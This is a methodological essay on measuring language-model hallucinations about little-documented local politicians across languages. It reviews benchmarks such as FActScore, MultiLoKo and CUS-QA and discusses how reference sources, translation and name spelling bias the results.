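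Absence from Wikidata is an imperfect sign that little has been written about a subject, who can still appear in thousands of web pages. The checking is also likely to be least reliable for obscure people, since the five search results may be about a namesake or may not mention the fact. The layers mix people with films, villages and companies, so the result isn't specific to politicians.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to the voter's situation. GPTKB often records a marriage under one spouse's name but not the other's. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 such cases and asked GPT-4.1 to name the spouse of the person whose entry lacked the marriage. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, gave an empty answer in 13% and hallucinated in the rest. That is a hallucination rate of about 86% by the formula used here. The people whose entries lacked the marriage may well be mostly the less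 famous spouses, though the paper doesn't examine this. If so, the model can state a fact when asked about a well-known person and get the same fact wrong when asked about their spouse.

Ghosh and colleagues also checked statements by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the model had attached the wrong fact, usually something related. For example, it named William McKinley, the United States president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley had represented a different Ohio district in Congress. In another nine statements, the subject was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent.

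The audit provides little evidence about differences between countries. It compares politicians only by party, in the United States and Germany, and it counts statements without testing whether they are true, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 is wrong more often about Germans. Positive statements, such as awards, were about equally common for Democrats and Republicans, at roughly 0.36 per politician. Negative ones, such as convictions, came to about one for every 240 Democrats and one for every 180 Republicans. The German figures for positive statements were similar, at 0.348 for the left and 0.330 for the right, but there were virtually no negative statements on either side. German politicians may have fewer convictions, English text may cover their scandals less, or the model may omit them more often.

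The audit shows that the model talks disproportionately about Americans, who make up 31.5% of the nationalities in GPTKB but 4.3% of the world's population. Indians make up 3.6% of the nationalities and 18.2% of the population, and Brazilians are not among the ten most frequent nationalities. Asking the questions in English probably exaggerates this imbalance, but the model's training text is likely responsible for much of it.

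### What Wikidata leaves out

Wikidata is free and covers many countries, so the number of statements in a person's entry is a convenient, though perhaps unreliable, measure of how much has been written about her. The Bundestag study by Haider and colleagues is a good test of this measure because the conditions are so favourable. Its subjects are national politicians in a rich country with a large volunteer community.

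Even there, Wikidata is thorough only on basic facts. It has a birthplace for 99.5% of the speakers and a political position for 97.9%, but an employer for only 9.7% and a spouse for 6.1%. It lists English as a language for about 1% of them, though far more German politicians than that surely speak it. German newspapers have reported the careers and marriages of many of these people, so a gap in Wikidata doesn't mean the press has written little about them.

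A long entry can be just as misleading. Many of the most common items in the Bundestag data are catalogue numbers. Over 99% of the speakers have an identifier from the GND, the authority file that German-speaking libraries use, and 58% have one from WorldCat, an international library catalogue. These numbers help researchers link databases but contain no information about a person's life. Importing twenty of them into a politician's entry would make her appear much better documented, even if nobody had written anything new about her. A count of Wikidata statements should at least exclude identifiers.

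Differences between countries are larger. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that Wikidata lists Czech as a language for 7.4% of the people it covers and Hindi for 0.17%, although Hindi has far more speakers. This gap must partly reflect how volunteers and institutions add data. The same study found that all the entries for people had a name in English, but only 18.2% had one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. A researcher who relied on Wikidata for Hindi spellings therefore could not search Hindi newspapers for most people.

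### Comparing the measures

Page views and the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover a person are easy to collect. Searching training text or news archives takes more work but comes closer to counting what people have written about a person. Each measure is affected differently when most of a person's coverage is on the radio, on paper or behind a paywall.

| Measure | Mostly on radio | Mostly in print | Mostly behind paywalls |
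|---|---|---|---|
| Views of her page in the home-language Wikipedia | Too high if many listeners look up a two-sentence article | Too high if newspaper readers look up a short article | Too high if subscribers look up a short article |
| Number of Wikipedia editions with a page on her | Usually zero or one | Usually zero or one | Usually zero or one |
| Wikidata statements | Records her post, if she has one, but rarely what she said on air | Depends on whether volunteers use paper sources | Depends on whether volunteers have subscriptions |
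| Search of open training text | Near zero unless stations publish transcripts | Near zero unless someone has scanned the papers | Finds headlines and opening lines; too low for a developer that licensed the articles |
| Search of local news archives | Misses broadcasts | High if a library has digitised the papers, even if no model has seen them | High, even if crawlers could not read the articles |

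Prominence and documentation need separate measures. A radio presenter in western Kenya might have a million listeners but only six web pages about her. A search of training text would give her a low score, which would be right for a closed-book test because a model has little text about her to learn from. But that score would be a poor measure of how many people know her name and might ask a chatbot about her. If she has a Wikipedia page, its page views would be a better one.

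If the deputy has no Wikipedia page, her page views are missing, and treating them as zero would put her level with people nobody has written about. Page views also jump during scandals and elections. A researcher should take the median over two or three years, so that a brief spike doesn't make an obscure politician look famous.

The number of editions hardly helps with local public figures. It can distinguish Lula from the deputy, but most state deputies will have a page in Portuguese or no page at all. The count therefore can't show which deputies have had more coverage. Automatically created pages also add noise, as the Cebuano example suggests.

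Local archives best reflect how people in the deputy's state learn about her. They also suit chatbots that search the web, if the chatbot can open the articles. A search of open training text is better for a closed-book test. Neither method can show what private text a company trained its model on, including any newspapers it paid for.

### A number for the deputy

Suppose a researcher searches the Portuguese part of FineWeb2 for the deputy's legal, ballot and parliamentary names, keeps the pages that also mention her state or the assembly, and is left with 400. The researcher reads a random 50 and finds that 30 are about her and the rest are about a dentist and a volleyball player. That suggests about 240 of the 400 pages are about her, but with a sample of 50, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 185 to 295.

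Many of those pages will be copies. If the researcher groups near-identical articles and removes the assembly's own press releases, perhaps 90 independent texts remain. For a Hindi-speaking politician, the researcher would also need to search for her name in Devanagari and in several Latin spellings, because newspapers and websites spell it differently.

The raw count is awkward to use because coverage is so unequal. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe training text as following a steep power law, in which most knowledge appears only rarely. A logarithm makes such counts easier to compare:

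documentation score = log₁₀(1 + number of independent texts)

The deputy's 90 texts give a score of 1.96. An Ohio representative with 110 texts would score 2.05 and be a close match, while a president with 900,000 would score 5.95. Going from 10 texts to 100 raises the score almost as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This seems reasonable, since a model probably gains more from the twentieth article about someone than from the twenty-thousandth. The scale also reduces the effect of counting errors. If the true number of texts were 135 instead of 90, the deputy's score would rise by less than 0.2.

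One score per person still doesn't show how often each fact about them appears. Of the 90 texts, 70 might name the deputy's party, 12 her committee and only one her previous profession. The 2022 study's method of counting documents that contain both the subject and the answer would show these differences, and its results would suggest that a model will do much better on her party than on her profession. The method also keeps the journalist's two thousand bylines from inflating the count for where she studied, because few of those articles will mention it. However, a simple program would count an article about the deputy's quarrel with another party as evidence that she belongs to that party, because the article contains both names.

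English web text is in FineWeb and Portuguese text is in FineWeb2, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* warns that the two collections may differ in crawl coverage and filtering. Even with better searching, an Ohioan and a Brazilian with equal counts might therefore have had different amounts of press. A researcher can check by taking, say, 200 articles from regional newspapers in each place and seeing how many are in the corresponding collection. If FineWeb contains 80 of the Ohio articles and FineWeb2 contains 20 of the Brazilian ones, a Brazilian with the same count as an Ohioan has probably had about four times as much press.

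For an open model trained on those collections, the score would still be the right basis for matching, since the model was not trained on the other articles. Outsiders don't know whether a commercial model with secret training data was trained on those articles, so the researcher should match the pairs twice, once on web text and once on newspaper archives, and report both results.

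## Choosing the language and wording of the questions

Once the researcher has found a well-matched representative in Ohio for the deputy, they can use a crossed design, asking about both people in both Portuguese and English. This separates the effect of the person from the effect of the language. If they instead asked about each person only in the language local voters would use, and the model did worse on the deputy, either the person or the language could be responsible.

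### Both people in both languages

Suppose a researcher puts the same questions about many such pairs to a model and finds these shares of false answers:

| | Asked in Portuguese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian deputies | 35% | 50% |
| Ohio representatives | 40% | 25% |

Each row compares languages while the people stay the same. The model gives 15 points more false answers about the deputies in English, and 15 points more about the Ohioans in Portuguese. Neither language is worse overall, because both average 37.5%. The model simply does better when the question is in the person's home language:

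home-language advantage = ((50 − 35) + (40 − 25)) ÷ 2 = 15 percentage points

Each column compares people within one language. A researcher who asked only in English would find 25 points more false answers about the Brazilians than about their counterparts, and one who asked only in Portuguese would find 5 points fewer. Averaged over both languages, the gap is 10 points. If the people in each pair are equally well documented, that gap is evidence of a country effect.

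Voters mostly ask about local figures in their own language, so the fabrication rates they encounter are 35% for Brazilians asking in Portuguese and 25% for Ohioans asking in English. That gap is also 10 points, but only because neither language is worse overall in this example. In general, it mixes the effect of the person asked about with the effect of the language.

The researcher should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't reuse its Portuguese answer in English. Abstentions should be counted separately in every cell. Otherwise a model that merely abstains more often in Portuguese would seem to know more in that language.

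In *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) applied this design to speakers of nine languages, including Hindi but not Portuguese or Swahili. They asked 12 openly available models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, for the birth date, birthplace, occupation and citizenship of 2,079 dead politicians, writers, actors and other creators. To equalise fame, they sorted people into bands by the number of Wikipedia editions that cover them and took the same number of speakers of each language from each band. This left 231 people per language, although 6,075 English speakers and 275 Hindi speakers had complete records.

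The language of the question made the biggest difference to accuracy. Asking in the public figure's home language did not consistently give the best results, and the effect of language depended on which fact the researchers asked for.

These people are much better documented than the deputy. Each has a page in at least nine Wikipedia editions, and each answer needed a label in all nine languages, which would exclude someone born in a village with no Polish label. The researchers took home languages from Wikidata's list of languages a person speaks or writes, which can differ from the language of the newspapers that cover them.

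### National leaders in nine languages

An older experiment compared languages and parts of the world directly. Between January and March 2024, Shafayat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write biographies of about 80 people who led countries in 2015. They chose 2015 at random from the years before language models became common, so that enough text about each leader would be online.

The request was "Write a biography of" followed by the name, in nine languages. GPT-4 translated the request and native speakers checked the result. GPT-3.5 then translated the biographies into English, and Mistral-7B split them into atomic facts and helped to check each one against English Wikipedia. These are the average shares of facts that Wikipedia supported:

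| Language | Africa | America | Asia | Europe | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4% | 64.1% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 63.3% |
| German | 62.2% | 64.2% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| Swahili | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 61.9% |
| English | 60.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| French | 59.5% | 65.5% | 60.9% | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| Bengali | 57.9% | 57.4% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Arabic | 49.3% | 55.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 51.5% |
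| Korean | 48.1% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Chinese | 45.3% | 50.2% | 47.9% | 51.4% | 48.7% |

The language mattered far more than the leader's continent. The largest gap between continents in any one language was 7.4 points, in Arabic, while the smallest gap between languages for any one continent was 14.8 points, for Asian leaders. GPT-4's biographies of African leaders were more accurate in Swahili than in English, and much less accurate in Chinese than in either.

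Shafayat and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-4 has a Western bias and is more accurate about North America and Europe. In six of the nine languages, its score is highest for America. The researchers also listed the 20 most accurate biographies in each language, and in almost every language most were of American and European leaders.

Their table doesn't support the conclusion well. European leaders score lowest in French and Korean, and tie with African leaders for lowest in English. Of the 20 leaders under "America", 16 governed Latin American or Caribbean countries, among them Raúl Castro of Cuba and Dilma Rousseff of Brazil. The other four led the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When the researchers looked at smaller regions, English leaned towards North America, but that region included only Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau.

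The differences between continents are also small enough to be due to chance. English scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across leaders. With 20 leaders per continent, the standard error of a difference between two continents is about 2.7 points, and the English scores were only 2.5 points higher for leaders from America than for those from Africa. By the same rough calculation, no gap between continents in any row exceeds two standard errors. America's lead in several languages is little extra evidence of a real difference, because the scores in each language are for the same 20 people.

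The leaders didn't hold equivalent offices either. The entries for Germany and Italy were ceremonial presidents, Joachim Gauck and Sergio Mattarella, while most of the leaders in the America column ran their governments. The foreign press writes less about ceremonial presidents, which could have lowered Europe's scores.

The gap between languages shrank quickly as models improved. GPT-3.5 scored 12% in Bengali and 57% in English, whereas GPT-4 scored 58% and 62%. GPT-4o, tested later, ranged from 51% in Arabic to 65% in Swahili. But Claude 3 Opus, another strong model of the time, scored 70% in English and only 36% in Bengali.

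### Whether the home language helps

Tests of local knowledge come closer to the deputy's case than biographies of presidents do. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) covers 31 languages and draws on the 6,000 most visited pages of each language's Wikipedia. Annotators rated passages from 1 (local, such as a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden) to 5 (global, such as YouTube), and the researchers dropped everything above 3. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer.

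Professionals translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions written in those languages into English. Each of the 30 languages therefore has two sets of questions, its own and the English ones, and both sets are available in that language and in English. The researchers compared scores on local questions in the original language with scores on the same questions in English, and called the difference the mother tongue effect.

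The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 34.4% of local questions correctly, with a 35-point gap between its best and worst languages. On average, it scored 6.1 points higher when questions were in the original language than when they were in English, compared with 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 points for GPT-4o. Hindi was an exception, as models did better on questions about Hindi topics when the questions were in English. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

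Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, tested newer models on Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian local knowledge. Native speakers looked for facts that perhaps 10,000 or more people in their country would know but few people elsewhere would. They wrote each question in their own language and in English. The research team checked every question and threw out 22%, some for being too obscure and others for being known worldwide. These are the percentages of text questions that four of the models answered correctly, first in English and then in the home language:

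| Model | Czechia | Slovakia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 / 29.6 | 25.6 / 19.6 | 34.1 / 25.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.1 / 60.0 | 48.3 / 47.7 | 54.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8 / 78.0 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 63.0 / 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7 / 83.1 | 70.2 / 73.3 | 72.2 / 73.2 |

The best score reported in the study's summary, just over 40%, applies only to openly available models under the strictest standard, which required answers to be correct, entirely true, relevant and fluent. GPT-5 got 70% to 83% of answers right under the ordinary standard.

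The table suggests that English helps weaker models and the home language helps stronger ones. Much of that pattern may come from the grader, Llama 3.3 70B, which passed about 8 wrong answers in every 100 in English but only 2 or 3 in the home languages. When native speakers graded Llama 3.3 70B's own answers to a separate set of questions, it did better in the home language for all three countries, by 6.2 points for Czechia, 0.4 for Slovakia and 4.1 for Ukraine. Lenient grading in English would also make GPT-5's advantage in the home languages look smaller than it is.

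Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, report a bigger home-language advantage. They asked 14 openly available models which country a politician, artist, athlete, city, landmark or festival was from, using about 800 questions in each of 13 languages, including Hindi and Swahili. Llama-3-70B, the best of these models, was wrong 2.4% of the time when the question was in the correct country's language, and 9.9% of the time in other languages. Several models placed the Saudi artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili.

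This experiment has a serious weakness, because the language of the question can reveal the answer. A model with no information about Al Shashai could guess "Saudi Arabia" just because the question was in Arabic, and in the home-language condition that guess is always right. A question about his birth year would have been a better test, because a model can't infer the year from the language.

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) has 36,047 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Fourteen openly available models answered 10,265 of them. The models did best in English, and slightly better in Hindi and Gujarati than in Marathi and Odia. On questions about India, the Indian model Krutrim-2 slightly outperformed bigger models that beat it on general knowledge, perhaps because its developers used more Indian text.

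But these results don't show that English is the better language for asking about an Indian politician. A language model generated most of the questions in English from Wikipedia articles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them. Bilingual annotators checked only about a tenth of the items, and mistakes in the rest could lower the Indian scores. Terdalkar and colleagues also count any answer in the wrong language as a hallucination, so a correct English answer to a Marathi question would raise their hallucination rate but not the rate as defined here.

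Overall, asking in the home language seems to help modestly when the model handles that language well, as it probably does Portuguese. When it doesn't, asking in English can help. The effect may be small for the strongest models of 2026, because they carried British and American facts over into Nigerian languages well in the tests by Afolabi and colleagues. But those facts appear in plenty of English text, whereas a model answering in English about the deputy would have to draw on a few Portuguese articles.

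### Why a fact can stay in one language

A bilingual person who learns in Portuguese that a deputy chairs a committee can usually say so in English, but a language model may not be able to. Training on a Portuguese article makes the model more likely to name the right committee when it continues similar Portuguese text. The fact will carry over to an English question only if the model's internal representations of the question are similar in both languages.

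The Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian questions provide good evidence of this. Libovický and colleagues translated them into each other's languages and tested Llama 3.3 70B on all the combinations:

| Questions about | In Czech | In Slovak | In Ukrainian | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 57.5% | 52.3% | 30.0% | 56.2% |
| Slovakia | 43.6% | 43.8% | 24.9% | 47.1% |
| Ukraine | 40.8% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 54.3% |

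The model handles Ukrainian well enough to answer more than half of the questions about Ukraine. Yet its accuracy on questions about Czechia falls by almost half when they are asked in Ukrainian. Bad translation can't explain such a big drop, because 90 of 100 sampled translations from Czech into Ukrainian were perfect and the rest had only minor problems. Czech and Slovak are similar languages written in the same alphabet, and the model transfers facts between them easily. English works about as well as the home language for all three countries, perhaps because models get so much practice connecting it with other languages during training.

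In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev took the questions that a model answered correctly in either the original language or English, and counted how many it got right in both. Even the best models got only 46% right in both. Some of the failures may be spelling differences, because the test required an exact match with a listed answer. Still, equal scores in two languages could come from quite different sets of facts.

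The overlap is hard to interpret without the training text. If a model correctly answers a question about a Brazilian singer in both languages, it may have carried the fact over from Portuguese or learned it separately from an English article. Hupkes and Bogoychev make this point about their own comparisons between models. The documentation scores by language would help, because if a deputy has 90 Portuguese texts and no English ones, a correct answer in English is much more likely to come from transfer.

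Earlier research reviewed by Iferroudjene and colleagues found that facts pass between languages mainly through shared embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent pieces of text. Names are probably important for this. "Recife" is spelled the same in Portuguese and English, so what the model has learned about it in one language is partly available in the other. That connection is lost when two languages write a name in different alphabets.

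### Spelling the names

A politician's name written in the Latin alphabet stays the same in an English question, except that some writers drop accents. Hindi newspapers print names in Devanagari script, so somebody has to respell them for an English question, and one common surname can become Chaudhary, Choudhary or Chowdhury. If the model has mostly learned one spelling and the researcher uses another, it may not recognize the politician or may confuse her with somebody else.

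The experiment on national leaders may show this effect. All five languages in the Latin alphabet averaged between 61% and 63%, even Swahili, which has far less text than Chinese. The four in other scripts averaged between 49% and 58%. Shafayat and colleagues took the spellings from Wikipedia where they could and otherwise had GPT-4 produce them. Native speakers checked a subset and found almost all of them right, so misspelling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But a correct spelling can still be rare in the model's training data.

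The scores also varied much more from leader to leader in Chinese, with a standard deviation of 23 points compared with 8.6 in English. GPT-4 may have recognised some of the Chinese names and written largely wrong biographies for others, but the researchers didn't test this.

Aggarwal and colleagues also found hints that a language's script affects accuracy. Models did better in Swahili and Turkish than the small amounts of text in those languages would suggest, which the researchers attribute to the Latin alphabet. Models made similar errors in Hindi and Nepali, which share a script, and in Russian and Ukrainian. In one case, Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but when asked in Hindi it misread the city's name as part of "Rio de Janeiro" and said it was in Brazil.

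A researcher can check whether spelling is the problem by adding a third version of each question, with English wording but the name in Devanagari. If the model does badly with the Latin spelling and well with the Devanagari one, it has learned the fact but fails to connect it to the Latin spelling. If a public figure's name has several Latin spellings, the researcher should use the one that person uses, and repeat some questions with the others.

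### Translating the questions

Translating a set of English questions is cheaper than writing new ones in every language, but it changes what the test measures. A Portuguese translation of an American quiz tests whether the model can discuss American topics in Portuguese. In *MultiLoKo*, GPT-4o's scores on translated and newly written questions differed by as much as 22 points for a single language. The ranking of models didn't change, so translated questions may be good enough for finding the best model, but they are a poor guide to how well any model serves Brazilians.

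Machine translation adds its own errors. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with Google Translate, GPT-4o's score fell by 4.5 points on average and by 21.6 points in the worst language. Libovický and colleagues judged only 57 of 100 Google translations from Czech into Slovak to be perfect, compared with 97 of 100 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's system translated through English and left English versions of names in the Slovak text.

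Brazilian ballot names would be especially prone to mistranslation. A translation program could turn "Professora Bebel" into "Teacher Bebel", and the surname "Reis" into "Kings", its literal meaning. The model would then be answering a question about someone who doesn't exist. The researcher should therefore have the questions translated without the names and insert the names afterwards.

For the deputy and the public figure paired with her, a Brazilian could write half the questions in Portuguese and an Ohioan the other half in English. Human translators could then put each half into the other language. Reporting the results for each half separately would show whether a model does worse on translated questions, regardless of whom they are about.

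### Saying which country the question means

A question in Portuguese about a deputy could refer to Brazil or Portugal, since both have deputies in their national parliaments. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) studied which country's answer models give when a question names no place. They wrote 44 questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", had them translated into 12 languages, including Portuguese and Hindi, and collected the right answers for 49 combinations of language and country. They tested 32 models, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

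In languages other than English, half of the responses included the answer for the United States, compared with the 26% expected because other countries sometimes share that answer. Most often, models gave the local answer and added the American one unprompted. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one, as when a model answered a French question about the signing of "the constitution" with the date of the American one. Within a language, models favoured countries with more people, such as Brazil over Portugal.

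Every question about the deputy should therefore name Brazil, her state and her office. The translators in this study were told to do the opposite and use a general Hebrew word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", because "Knesset" would have shown the model which country the question was about. A test of local figures should use local terms, such as "Assembleia Legislativa".

Naming the country doesn't remove the problem completely. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named it, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a bigger share of those mistakes were American answers. Such mistakes could produce a pure country effect. The study is about laws and institutions, so it doesn't show that the same happens with biographies. A researcher could check by counting how many false statements about the deputy have an American form, such as a district or a two-year term.

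### How many of the questions concern people

None of these tests focuses on living local public figures, and several barely involve people:

| Test | Size | Questions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Iferroudjene and colleagues | 2,079 people | All, but everyone is dead |
| Libovický and colleagues | 2,807 text questions | 44% to 50% contain a person's name, depending on the country |
| Hupkes and Bogoychev | 500 questions per language | No count, but a name is the most common kind of answer |
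| Aggarwal and colleagues | About 800 questions per language | No count, but they include politicians, artists and athletes |
| Mor-Lan and colleagues | 44 questions per language | One, about the first minister of defence |
| Terdalkar and colleagues | 36,047 questions | Famous people are one of 19 general topics; none of the 10 Indian topics is about people |

A question that contains a name isn't always about the person named. "Which bridge did this architect design?" tests knowledge of the bridge as much as of the architect. Libovický and colleagues report that 13% of the Czech and Slovak questions and 24% of the Ukrainian ones contain a politician's name, but they warn that their name-recognition software was built for English.

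The tests are therefore better evidence of how facts transfer between languages than of how often models fabricate claims about politicians. There is little reason to think facts about deputies transfer more easily than facts about castles, and they may transfer less easily, because people share names more often than castles do.

### Biographies and single facts

Shafayat and colleagues asked for whole biographies, while most of the other tests ask for one fact at a time. An open request such as "Who is she?" is closer to what a voter would type. It can also reveal fabrications that single-fact questions would miss, such as a false criminal charge. But the model can leave out facts it would get wrong if asked directly, and vague statements count as much as precise ones. "She attended a well-known university" and "She attended the Federal University of Pernambuco" would each count as one correct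 fact.

Single-fact questions let the researcher control what the model is asked. The model gets the same ten questions about the deputy and the Ohioan in both languages, and each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. The facts need to differ in how easy they are to guess. A model can often guess a party correctly from a short list, but it is very unlikely to guess a date of birth correctly. The wording must also not presuppose a scandal.

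Instructions about the form of the answer can distort results more than one might expect. Hupkes and Bogoychev told models to reply with only a name, a number or a place, so that a program could mark the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept writing out its reasoning on the English questions but not in other languages, so the program couldn't find its English answers. It scored 4.8% in English and appeared to have a mother tongue effect of 24 points, which didn't reflect its knowledge. The researchers noticed this and left the model out of their comparisons between languages. An instruction to "produce a year only" may also make a model less likely to reply that it doesn't know the year.

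Ordinary changes of phrasing seem to matter less. Libovický and colleagues tried several versions of their instructions, some formal and some colloquial. The standard deviation of the scores was usually about one point and never more than 3.2. A researcher should still use a few phrasings for each question, because individual answers can change even when the average stays the same.

It is best to use both kinds of question, and to report both the number and the percentage of false statements in each biography. In the experiment on national leaders, GPT-4 wrote longer biographies in English than in Bengali, with many more facts. Suppose it makes 40 statements about the deputy in English, of which 75% are true, and 20 in Portuguese, of which 70% are true. The English biography has the better score, but it contains 10 false statements about her and the Portuguese one contains 6.

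## Checking the answers against a reliable record

To count the false statements in a biography, a researcher needs a reliable record to check them against. An encyclopedia is usually enough for a president, but the evidence about a deputy may be in a state gazette or a regional newspaper. A grader that checks only Wikipedia will therefore often mark true statements as false.

### From a biography to a score

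Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method that most multilingual biography tests have adapted. Once a model has split the biography into atomic facts, a search program finds the passages in the reference source that best match each fact, and a grader decides whether those passages support it. The last step is simple arithmetic:

score for one biography = supported facts ÷ all facts in the biography

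A model's FActScore is an average over the people it wrote about, excluding those for whom it declined to answer. The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally, so an invented criminal charge lowers the score no more than a wrong birth year does. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

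Because a very short biography can score well, Min and colleagues recommend publishing the number of facts and the share of abstentions next to the score. They added a length penalty later, in their software. A release note on Safety CLI compares it to the penalty in BLEU, a measure of translation quality, and PyPI's *FActScore* page gives a default threshold of 10 facts. In BLEU's form, the program would multiply the score of a biography with n facts, where n is below 10, by:

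penalty = e^(1 − 10/n)

Suppose that English Wikipedia has a three-sentence article on the deputy, and that a chatbot's biography of her contains ten atomic facts. This table shows what a grader would find in the article, and what a diligent local reporter would find elsewhere:

| Statement | English Wikipedia | Local records |
|---|---|---|
| She is a Brazilian politician | Supported | Supported |
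| She was born in Recife | Supported | Supported |
| She was born in 1971 | Supported | Supported |
| She won her seat in 2018 | Supported | Supported |
| She won it again in 2022 | Not mentioned | Supported |
| She chairs the water committee | Not mentioned | Supported |
| She used to teach chemistry | Not mentioned | Supported |
| She wrote a law on rural wells | Not mentioned | Supported |
| She has a law degree | Not mentioned | Contradicted |
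| Prosecutors charged her in 2019 over school-meal money | Not mentioned | Not found |

Wikipedia supports four of the ten facts, so the score is 40%. The length penalty doesn't apply, because the biography has ten facts. If the chatbot had stopped after the first four, the biography would have been entirely true, but the penalty would have reduced its score from 100% to 22%, lower than the score of the version with the invented charge.

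How a sentence is split into facts also affects the score. The statement about the charge could count as one fact or as three (a charge, its year and its subject). In a study by Min and colleagues, human experts revised the facts a model had extracted, splitting 18% of them further and merging 34%.

One unsupported claim can also lower the score more than once. A biography of the singer Ylona Garcia said she appeared in a television programme, which her Wikipedia article didn't support, and the splitter produced a separate fact stating that the programme was a TV show. Annotators labelled such facts "irrelevant", but the published figures show that they still count in the total. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the rest were abstentions. Its score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of those three percentages.

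### True facts that count as false

According to the local records, eight of the ten statements about the deputy are true, so her biography should score 80%. Checked against English Wikipedia, it scores only 40%. If the matched representative in Ohio had an article that covered everything, an equally accurate biography of her would score 80%. The researcher would then find a gap of 40 percentage points between Brazil and the United States, caused entirely by the reference source.

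This mistake is easy to make with FActScore because its "not supported" label covers both statements that Wikipedia contradicts and statements that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues examined 30 of the statements with this label that came from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Thirteen of them contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven counted as wrong mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention them where one would expect it to. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which could easily be true.

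The researchers also tested how often statements labelled unsupported are in fact true. They took 30 such statements that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and searched the whole web for evidence. Three were true, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere. With so small a sample, the real share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Everyone in the study had an English Wikipedia page, so the share is probably higher for people like the deputy, who may have a very short page or none.

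Despite this problem, the study's main result about fame holds. In 2023, ChatGPT made far more false statements about obscure people than about famous ones, at least among those with a Wikipedia page. Its score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. If 10% of the unsupported statements about the least known were actually true, their score would rise to about 24%, and if 27% were true, it would still rise only to about 39%.

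### Wikipedia in other languages

Shafayat and colleagues point out that many local politicians have no English Wikipedia article, and they tested whether articles in other languages could be used instead. Human annotators had already checked ChatGPT's biographies of the 157 people in the test. GPT-3.5 translated Wikipedia articles about these people from eight other languages into English, and the researchers graded the biographies against each translation. They then compared the results with the annotators' scores.

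Scores based on English Wikipedia nearly matched the annotators' scores. Scores based on French, Spanish and German Wikipedia had moderate errors, and those based on Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic Wikipedia had larger ones. The error grew steadily as the articles got shorter, which makes sense because shorter articles leave out more true facts.

To check that length was responsible, the researchers collected 10,000 people from each Wikipedia and kept the 100 with the longest articles who also had an article in English. They had a model write English biographies of these people and graded each biography against both articles. The same relationship with length appeared. Even these unusually long articles were much shorter than the English ones on the same people. The Spanish articles averaged 3,354 words after translation, compared with 6,896 for the English. For Swahili, the averages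 were 866 and 5,003.

Combining Wikipedias in several languages reduced the error. With the Asian languages together, it was about 20 percentage points, smaller than with any one of them. With all the European languages, or all eight languages, it was close to zero.

That is encouraging for anyone studying people who are famous in several countries, but of little use for studying state deputies, because Shafayat and colleagues say they have no solution for a person with only one brief article. They also did not account for contradictions between Wikipedias, which are most likely with controversial politicians.

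### Records that cover a state deputy

FActScore's software can work with a different reference source. According to PyPI, the user supplies a file of titles and texts, and the program searches that instead of Wikipedia. A researcher could put everything they have collected about the deputy under her name. The difficulty is knowing what each kind of record can prove, and especially what it means when a record contains nothing:

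| Kind of fact | Where to look | What it means if nothing turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments and laws | Official gazette, assembly journal | The statement is probably false, if no issues are missing |
| Candidacies and election results | Electoral court's register | The statement is probably false |
| Charges and convictions | Court registers | Little, unless the search covers every relevant court |
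| Earlier career, disputes, public remarks | Local press | Very little |

An official gazette is the periodical in which a government publishes its formal acts. It can show that a deputy became chair of a committee on a particular day, but not why she got the job or whether she did it well. The government also writes it, so anything contested needs checking against independent sources.

Court registers are essential for checking the most damaging statements, but they are easy to misread. A search by name can return cases against other people, so the researcher has to match a second detail, such as a date of birth. A search can also miss a case that a judge has sealed. A charge, a conviction and an acquittal on appeal are separate events, and a chatbot that reports the conviction without the acquittal omits the most important fact.

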